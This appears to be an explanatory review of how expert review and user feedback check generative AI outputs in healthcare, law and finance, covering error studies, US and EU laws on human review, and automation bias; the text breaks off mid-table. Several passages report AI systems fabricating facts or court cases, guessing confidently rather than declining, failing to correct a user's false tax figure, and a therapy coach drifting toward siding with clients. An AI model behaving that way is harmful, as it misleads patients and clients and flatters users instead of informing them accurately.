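# Expert review and user feedback as quality control for generative AI in healthcare, law and finance

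## What expert review and user feedback are meant to do

Expert review and user feedback are two ways to control the quality of generative AI, software that writes text, summarises documents or proposes decisions on request. In expert review, someone qualified in the field checks an output and can approve, correct or reject it. User feedback consists of users' ratings, edits, complaints and other reactions. Hospitals, law firms and financial firms use both because they now use generative AI for work that a licensed person or firm must answer for, such as clinic notes, court briefs and letters to investors.

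An expert reviewer can stop a faulty output before it does harm. User feedback usually arrives too late for the output that prompted it, but developers can use it to improve the system. Both depend on somebody noticing the fault, which is harder with generative AI than with older software.

### How generative AI differs from software with fixed outputs

A payroll program applies rules that programmers wrote. The same figures always give the same result, so a tester who has checked a calculation once can rely on it afterwards. An AI system that writes text uses a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token based on probabilities.

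Language models can write probable sentences that are false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces these errors to two causes. First, the text used in the initial stage of training isn't labelled true or false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and the model may produce a likely-looking date. Second, most tests count only correct answers, which favours guessing over saying "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. Readers can't easily tell a sound answer from a guess by the prose, since both read equally well.

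The answers also vary from run to run. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. When developers set it to zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but the answers can still differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the servers process requests in groups whose size depends on traffic. Group size affects the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in a sum can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. When the engineers made the order independent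 of group size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Language models can give different answers to the same professional question. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared treatment recommendations for 107 cases of liver, pancreatic and bile duct disease when researchers put each case to a model four times. On average, the later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent model, and in 30.2% for GPT-4o. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard questions from real court cases and found that leading models of the time sometimes picked one party as the winner and sometimes the other when given the same question. In finance, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, got perfectly consistent outputs from two small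 models at temperature zero and only 12.5% consistency from the largest model they tried. A firm can therefore reduce the variation by its choice of model and set-up. If it has not done so, the next client to ask the same question may get a different answer from the one an expert approved.

The errors that matter most for reviewers are fabrications, which are invented statements such as a court case that does not exist, and omissions, which leave out something the output should have contained. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted both at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians tried an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. The physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 drafts. Of these, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had fabrications, and 5.3% had an error that could have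 seriously harmed the patient if left uncorrected.

Omissions seem to be the larger problem in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on cases where a physician had asked a specialist for help, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omissions are also harder to spot, because a reviewer can look up a suspicious citation but will only notice a missing blood test if they know it should be there. Fabrication has become rare in the best new models, at least on short factual questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, meaning that the model answered wrongly on 4% of the questions it did not get right and gave partial answers or refused on the rest. The test does not measure what a model would leave out of a long clinical note.

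### What makes a sector regulated

In a regulated sector, the law or a professional body with legal powers decides who may do the work, and a licensed person or firm is responsible for the result. Bad work mostly harms the patient or client, who often cannot judge its quality. General-purpose AI models hold no professional licence. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) points out that they do not go through the pre-market review or professional oversight that governs medical practice, and that developers set their guardrails themselves. According to Wu and colleagues, developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

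*Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives a small example of what that responsibility involves. A patient at a cardiology clinic told the cardiologist about their history of cancer, and the AI scribe's draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The clinic caught the error. If the cardiologist had signed the note, the record would have shown them giving advice on cancer treatment, which is outside their specialty.

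*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) mentions a US sanctions order of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

In the finance example, the British consumer group Which? asked several public chatbots questions about money and travel. One question deliberately gave the yearly allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound, a business news site, reported that ChatGPT and Copilot answered confidently without correcting the figure, and that a saver who followed their answers could have broken the tax rules. No licensed adviser reviewed the chatbots' answers before users saw them. An investment firm that sent its customers the same answer would be responsible for it.

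### Forms of expert review

The strictest form of expert review is review before release, in which an expert must finish checking each output before it reaches a patient, client, court or customer. Much of the literature calls this keeping a "human in the loop". It takes expert time on every output. In sampled review, experts check only a share of the outputs, selected at random or by risk, and often do so after release. This takes less time, but it misses faults outside the sample, and faults inside the sample may already have reached someone. In escalation, the system passes a case to a person when it is not allowed to decide the case itself, but it may fail to pass on a case that it should.

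A firm can also have a panel of experts mark a system's answers to test cases before launch. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful variant called silent deployment. The tool runs on real cases and the hospital stores its drafts, but no clinician sees them during care, so experts can mark realistic work without putting patients at risk. Such a test cannot show how clinicians will behave once they see the drafts.

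Many systems combine several of these forms. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of Grow Therapy, an American company, use between therapy sessions. Clients have had 352,649 conversations with it. Licensed therapists tested the coach before launch. During a conversation, a second language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. If the risk looks serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the treating therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

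Afterwards, another model scores every conversation and clinicians read some of them. They start with the safety events, read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of conversations the automated checks did not flag. Clinicians confirmed low quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones, so sampling by risk does help them find poor conversations. Without the random sample, though, the company would have little chance of discovering what the automated scoring misses.

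Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every message would be worse as well as slower, citing research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. This is a fair point about attention, but their data do not settle whether full review would be worse. They do not report how many conversations clinicians read or compare the design with full review, and three of the five authors work for the company.

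### Forms of user feedback

Ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, are the easiest kind of feedback to collect. They record whether a user liked an answer, not whether it was correct. A client who cannot recognise an invented court case may rate the memo that contains it highly. Complaints give more detail, but users have to notice the problem and take the trouble to report it.

Edits seem more informative because they show exactly which words a professional rejected, but they are hard to interpret. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 960 drafts. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about 15% of the drafts untouched. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, probably reflecting personal habit as well as the quality of the drafts. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that light editing can mean either an accurate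 draft or a careless reader. The human version can also be wrong. They cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error explained nearly half of the disagreements. A hospital that wants to learn from edits therefore needs someone to decide, at least for a sample, which version was right.

When someone rates or edits an answer, the feedback is stored in a database. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same, so the next user gets answers from the same model. The feedback has an effect only if somebody uses it to change the system's instructions, the documents it searches, its thresholds for escalation or the model itself.

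Grow Therapy's clinicians prompted two such changes. They found that the coach was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to side with clients in conflicts with other people. The company traced this partly to how much earlier conversation the model received, because over many turns its responses increasingly reflected the client's view of events. The company then reduced that amount. Scult and colleagues report that follow-up checks showed improvement in both cases. Changing the model itself requires further training. Developers may use ratings to build a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to guide that training.

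### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule can show what the value of a review depends on. It is an illustration and not a published standard. Review an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, and d is the detection rate, or the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. L is the loss an uncorrected error would cause, and c is the cost of one review.

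Suppose that 1% of outputs contain a serious error, each such error would cost $5,000, and a review costs $20. With a detection rate of 0.6, a review prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30 of losses on average, which is more than it costs. With a detection rate of 0.3, it prevents only $15, and the firm loses an average of $5 per review. The break-even detection rate is 0.4. The consultancy BCG similarly advises firms to count review time in the business case for an AI system and to require more review where the risk is higher.

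The rule is hard to apply because firms often do not know d. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on trainee doctors and AI scribes, reports that published studies of scribes in use measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. BCG suggests comparing the error rate in tests with the rate at which reviewers reject outputs. If tests lead a firm to expect 20% of answers to be wrong and reviewers flag 5% of all answers, d is at most 0.25, unless the system performs better in use than in tests. A firm can also plant deliberate errors and count how many its reviewers find.

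The value of p is also uncertain. Physicians at Davis noticed serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, but they may have missed others. The value also depends heavily on the system. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across individual models.

p and d are also not independent. When errors become rare, reviewers may slip into automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. Suppose that a better model halves p in the example to 0.5%, but d drops from 0.6 to 0.3 because reviewers relax. The share of outputs that go out with a serious error then falls from 0.4% to only 0.35%, whereas it would have fallen to 0.2% if d had stayed at 0.6.

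Some harms, such as a missed cancer, have no agreed price, so any figure for L involves an unstated moral judgement. A firm may also set L too low by counting its own fines and refunds but not the harm to the patient or client. The law may require a qualified person to review the output regardless of the result of this calculation.

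## Laws that depend on whether a qualified person reviewed the output

A law can forbid the use of certain AI outputs until a qualified person has checked them. It can also lift another duty, usually the duty to tell people that AI wrote the text, if a qualified person has reviewed the output. Between them, two California statutes, one Illinois statute and the EU's AI Act use both approaches. Lawyers' duties to courts and the rules for banks and securities firms have other legal sources. Utah has waived part of its prescribing law for one AI system.

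How these laws apply depends largely on what counts as review. For example, it is hard to say whether a clinician who approves fifty AI drafts in ten minutes has reviewed them. That is 12 seconds per draft, enough to read about 50 words at an ordinary speed but not to look anything up in the patient's record.

### California's AB 3030: messages to patients

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health to include a disclaimer that AI generated the communication and instructions for reaching a human. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the communication. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start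 and end of an audio message. Appointment reminders, bills and other administrative messages fall outside the law, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review.

Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. The reviewer can be anyone licensed or certified under the part of California's code that governs the health professions, and need not be a physician, know the patient or work in the relevant specialty. The statute does not define "read and reviewed" or require the clinic to keep proof. If a clinic sends an unreviewed message without the disclaimer, the state can use its ordinary enforcement powers over licensed facilities. One of the state's two medical boards has jurisdiction over a physician who breaks the rule.

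Suppose the fifty drafts are replies to patients who asked about their test results. The clinician has probably read the short ones. It is arguable whether she also reviewed them, because the law uses both "read" and "review", and a court could decide that reviewing a message means comparing it with the patient's record. But the question may never reach a court, because the patient sees no disclaimer and can't tell from the message whether the clinician spent 12 seconds on it, spent ten minutes on it or wrote it herself.

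Hasty review can leave the patient worse off than no review. A message approved in 12 seconds may have had hardly any check, yet lack the disclaimer and the way to reach a person that come with an unreviewed message. A clinic that expects the disclaimer to put patients off also has a reason to review as quickly as it thinks the law allows.

A newer Californian law covers clinical decisions but does not settle how much checking is enough. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that the wording softened. An early version would have required clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on the output of clinical decision software. The version enacted on 30 September 2026 requires reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment.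 A clinician who chose to rush through fifty recommendations would still have had that ability, even though she did not use it. If the clinic set the pace, she could argue that it took the ability away. The law is firmer in barring clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders.

### California's SB 1120: insurers' decisions on medical necessity

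California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, requires review when a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether to pay for it. The act applies to health plans and their contractors, whether they assess a request before, during or after the treatment. *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, by the law firm Fenwick, also lists disability insurers. The rules cover algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, and have applied since 1 January 2025.

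The reviewer must make the decision, not just approve a draft. *Healthcare AI 2025* (Brown and Grimm, 2025) explains that an insurer may not deny, delay or modify care solely on the basis of an algorithm, and that a licensed physician or qualified health professional must review and decide the question. Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI* says this person needs expertise in "the specific clinical issues at hand". Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* adds that the reviewer must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records.

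These accounts differ on whether the requirement covers approvals. Brown and Grimm say it does, while Cohen Healthcare Law mentions only delays, modifications and denials. If an insurer may automate approvals, it needs physicians only for the cases it might refuse, which are also the cases in which a mistake deprives a patient of care.

Refusing fifty requests in ten minutes would break this law much more clearly than sending fifty hasty messages would break AB 3030, because nobody can go through a medical history in 12 seconds. The insurer must also communicate the decision to the patient and the provider who requested the treatment, both of whom have a reason to object. They will not know how long the reviewer took, but a regulator might be able to find out, since Brown and Grimm mention a duty to document how the decision was made and Fenwick mentions audit requirements. The California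 Legislature's digest of the bill notes that a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, said in a statement from his office that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care. The law formally achieves that by requiring a person to make the decision, but it cannot ensure that the person would have decided the same way without seeing the software's answer.

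### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois requires review of some AI outputs and bans others. Under the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, a licensed therapist may not let AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations without the therapist's "review and approval". This duty applies to psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other licensed professions. The definition of who is covered excludes physicians, so psychiatrists have no duty to review under the Act.

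The Act bans some uses of AI even if a qualified person reviews the output. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in therapeutic communication with clients. The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include emotional support and reassurance. Grow Therapy's AI coach, which talks to clients between sessions, could violate this rule in Illinois no matter how carefully clinicians sampled its conversations. The company might argue that the coach is self-help material, which the Act exempts if it is available to the public and does not purport to offer therapy.

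The Act regulates session notes more lightly. A therapist may use AI to prepare them but keeps "full responsibility" for what it produces. If the software records or transcribes the session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and give written consent. The Act does not separately require therapists to review the notes, although their responsibility for them is a reason to do so.

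If the fifty drafts are treatment plans, the therapist has approved them, so any dispute would be about whether she reviewed them. Like AB 3030, the law does not define "reviewed". After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. If it found no real review and counted each plan as a separate violation, the maximum would be $500,000. This is a stronger deterrent than California's disclaimer rule, but it depends on somebody noticing that the plans were poor or that the therapist worked implausibly fast.

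### The EU AI Act: oversight of high-risk systems

The human oversight rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A tool that only drafts clinic notes or client letters does not become high-risk merely because a hospital or bank uses it.

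The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own business. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few other laws mention.

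According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the people a deployer puts in charge of overseeing the system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

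Neither article requires reviewers to hold a professional licence, and in general neither requires a person to check every output. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although some police and border uses may be exempt. The Act does not require this kind of confirmation for diagnoses or loan decisions.

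These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in products covered by safety legislation, including medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. It also weakens a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

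Once the rules apply, a hospital clinician who accepts fifty treatment recommendations from a high-risk system in ten minutes will not necessarily have broken either article, because both regulate the conditions for oversight and not each act of checking. The hospital faces a greater legal risk. If it gave her so many cases that she could not examine them, it probably failed to provide the "necessary support", though the Act does not mention time or workload. The logs might help prove this if they record when she opened and approved each case.

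*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of labour, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The point about context seems right in the hospital example, where a provider can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance but cannot control how many cases the hospital assigns to one clinician.

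### The EU AI Act: published text

Article 50(4) works like AB 3030 but defines review much more clearly. An organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label the text if AI generated or altered it. No label is required if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

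The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 define human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, "cursory editorial approval" and merely having an editorial policy do not qualify. The text loses its exemption from labelling if an AI system makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off. A firm that runs an approved article through a chatbot for a final rewrite would therefore have to review it again or label it.

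This definition covers only a small part of the work that hospitals, law firms and financial firms do with AI. The Commission's examples of covered text include an article comparing how different diets affect a disease, and investor information in a listed company's report on its website. Private professional correspondence is not covered, even though a patient or client may rely on it. The Commission also excludes a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law. The EU therefore defines review most carefully for texts that anyone can read and challenge.

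Suppose a clinician approves fifty AI-generated health articles for a hospital's website, spending 12 seconds on each. She could not have checked the facts in that time, so the articles would fail the human-review test in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, and the hospital would have to label them as AI-generated. Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

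Review is still hard to prove, because a published article does not show how carefully anyone read it. A voluntary code of practice helps somewhat. Its signatories commit to having policies for review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An inspector can compare a written policy with actual practice, although under the Commission's guidelines the policy itself does not count as review.

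### Whether such laws make outputs safer

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He concluded that the policies can do harm because putting a person nominally in charge makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

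*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the first step of this argument. In it, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately after their decision.

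The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Following the labels also kept them from seeing evidence against the labels, because the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover on their own.

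Physicians who considered the AI less reliable, or who viewed AI in general less favourably, did not depend significantly less on its labels. This is discouraging for Article 14, which relies partly on awareness of automation bias, although the experiment did not test a warning about the bias. The task was also artificial, because the physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, whereas a clinician reviewing a draft message can compare it with the record if she has time.

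The reply to Green is that these laws have a purpose even when reviewers miss errors. They settle in advance who is responsible, so an Illinois therapist cannot blame the software for a bad treatment plan. They also create a record that a court or regulator can examine. On this view, the deployer has to be able to prove what it did. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives similar advice on Article 26, saying that organisations will be judged on whether they can show how they use, monitor and log each system.

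This reply is good for SB 1120 and Article 26, which do create records, but weak for AB 3030, which requires no record of the review and removes the disclaimer that would have told the patient to be careful. A record can also place responsibility on the wrong person. If a hospital assigns a clinician fifty drafts and allows ten minutes, a log that shows only her approvals makes her look careless and the hospital blameless, which is the shifting of blame that Green describes. Article 26 handles this better because it requires the organisation to provide competent and supported reviewers.

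Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan. Public approval would be hard to require of a private clinic or bank, but a regulator could still require evidence. For example, a hospital could have to report how often its clinicians catch deliberately planted errors under their normal workload.

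None of the provisions described here requires a firm to measure its reviewers' detection rate. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to carry out or enforce the AI Act's oversight duty, or who the overseer should be. She overstates the last point, since Article 26 lists the qualities an overseer needs, but she is largely right that the methods are unspecified. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds it still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Regulators have until December 2027, when the first of the high-risk duties applies, to develop tests for these.

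## Physicians checking AI-drafted messages and notes

Patients in the United States often write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their health record. A study covered by Olsen (2026) in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* found that they wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Many hospitals now use generative AI to draft the replies. More than 100 health systems use it in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A clinician is supposed to check every draft before it is sent. This is one of the few uses of generative AI for which researchers have measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

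### How a draft reaches the patient or the record

A patient writes, for example, that her stomach has hurt since she started new tablets. Her message arrives in the clinician's inbox in the hospital's health record software. The software sends the message to a language model with instructions and, in some hospitals, information from the patient's record. When the clinician opens the message, a draft reply appears with it. The clinician can send the draft unchanged, edit it, or discard it and write a new reply. In California, a reply the clinician has reviewed does not need the disclaimer that AB 3030 otherwise requires.

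Clinicians discard most AI-drafted messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three live pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, the share later rose to 35.8%, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Notes of visits go through more steps than replies to messages. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI scribe records the conversation, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note for the clinician to approve. Errors can enter in the transcript or in the note. In one test, a speech recognition system turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Products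 also differ in what their language models leave out. When researchers gave several scribes the same visit, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent. A clinician can check a note against her memory of the visit, but to check a reply to a message she has only the patient's words and the record.

### An experiment with four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the main experiment on such replies in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics lists:

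- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately correct the error in each faulty draft, which means 25% to 35% succeeded. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts.

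Many physicians edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 13 let each error through, so at least four per draft changed something else and left the error in place. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would have included these drafts, even though the errors remained.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% believed they were safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 physicians who believed the drafts were safe had just approved a reply with a serious error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound, which would be a form of automation bias.

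The detection rate of one third is a rough estimate. Five of the 20 physicians corrected the ketoacidosis draft, so the true rate for that draft could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Four errors are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of them and nobody would come to harm, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. On the other hand, errors may be rarer in practice than in the study, where 22% of the drafts were faulty, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when they are rare. In a simulation with cancer patients' messages that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

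Unlike in the experiment, clinicians in live use can also ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. They may therefore send fewer faulty drafts unedited than the experiment suggests, although some edited drafts will still contain the error.

The biggest gap in the design is that all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis if they had written the replies unaided. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to know this, because its physicians have to answer the messages either way.

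### Whether a draft saves work

Hospitals adopt these tools mainly to save clinicians' time. However, Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) reported that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. It cited a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system.

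*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrower claim. The health system was not using AI drafts for live messages, so the researchers had no edits to observe, and they did not time anyone. They set aside 144,000 of the conversations for training models and tested the models on 700 messages. For each message, they compared the AI's draft with a reply a clinician had written without it and estimated how much of the draft the clinician would have had to change.

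A second language model made the comparison. It took the clinician's reply one sentence at a time and looked for content in the draft that the clinician could have kept without changing the meaning. A sentence with such a counterpart counts as a match (M), and a sentence without one counts as an expected addition (A). Each sentence then left over in the draft counts as an expected deletion (D). The score, called edit-F1, is

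2M / (2M + A + D)

A draft that contains everything the clinician wanted and nothing else scores 1, and a draft with no usable content scores 0. On a small test set, the second model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on whether a sentence had a match.

Suppose a clinician would write five sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match hers (M = 2). She must add three (A = 3) and delete eight (D = 8), so the score is 4/15, or about 0.27. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its instructions described the kinds of content a reply might need. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. But the formula measures the reduction against deleting the whole draft and writing the whole reply, and a clinician who starts without a draft has nothing to delete. In the example, the draft saves her from writing two sentences but makes her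 read and remove eight, so it reduces her work only if removing a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one.

This shows how a draft could create more work than it saves, but the method probably overstates how much editing clinicians would do. It assumes the clinician changes the draft until it matches the reply she would have written, but a real clinician may accept a different reply that is just as good. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24, slightly below that of the best model. Much of the predicted editing therefore reflects differences in judgement and preference between clinicians rather than mistakes by the AI.

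Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that a clinician who has to edit 75% of an AI-drafted message may be better off writing it from scratch. He guesses that the share that needs editing must fall below 30% before drafts bring a substantial benefit. He also said physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

Studies of live use have found small or inconsistent time savings. At New York University, clinicians who used a draft replied about 7% (20 seconds) faster, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. In *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, Overton (2026) describes a study in which using a draft was associated with faster replies, but adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround times and no reduction in after-hours work. This may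 be because clinicians choose drafts for the messages that are easiest to answer, which would make the drafts look more useful than they are.

Hu and colleagues include one live trial in which physicians spent more time reading and no less time replying. In another, times did not change, but clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion. Drafts may therefore make the work feel easier without making it much shorter. Nobody has shown that drafts usually lengthen the work. But if they normally save 20 seconds, carefully checking a draft against the patient's record could easily take that long.

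### How much clinicians say they check

The physicians in Biro's experiment knew that their task was to review drafts, but in ordinary work clinicians also decide how closely to check them. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about drafting clinical documents with AI. Of the 126 respondents, 56 drafted documents this way at least weekly, mostly using ChatGPT for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

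On average, these regular users reported checking 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Users who had found such an error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among the others. Users who trusted the AI more checked less, but the survey cannot show whether trust leads people to check less or whether people who check less find fewer reasons for distrust.

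Stoiacovici and colleagues caution that incomplete checking is not necessarily careless. An experienced user may read closely where errors are likely and skim the rest, and the survey could not distinguish this from complacency. The figures are also users' own estimates, which probably overstate how much they check. The 70% figure does not measure how many errors users catch, because a person can read every line and still miss an error.

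Whether selective checking is sensible depends on how clinicians choose what to check. It makes sense to skim a translated appointment letter because little can go wrong in it, but skimming a discharge summary because it reads well is much riskier. Planting errors in both routine and high-risk documents would show whether a hospital's staff choose by risk or by how well the text reads. At the Romanian hospital, only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on using AI.

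### Dictated notes before generative AI

Older research on dictation seems to give a more favourable picture of review. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition in which human review reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. That study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), shows that non-physicians were responsible for most of the reduction.

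Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared all three versions of each note with their own careful transcript of the recording.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
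|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
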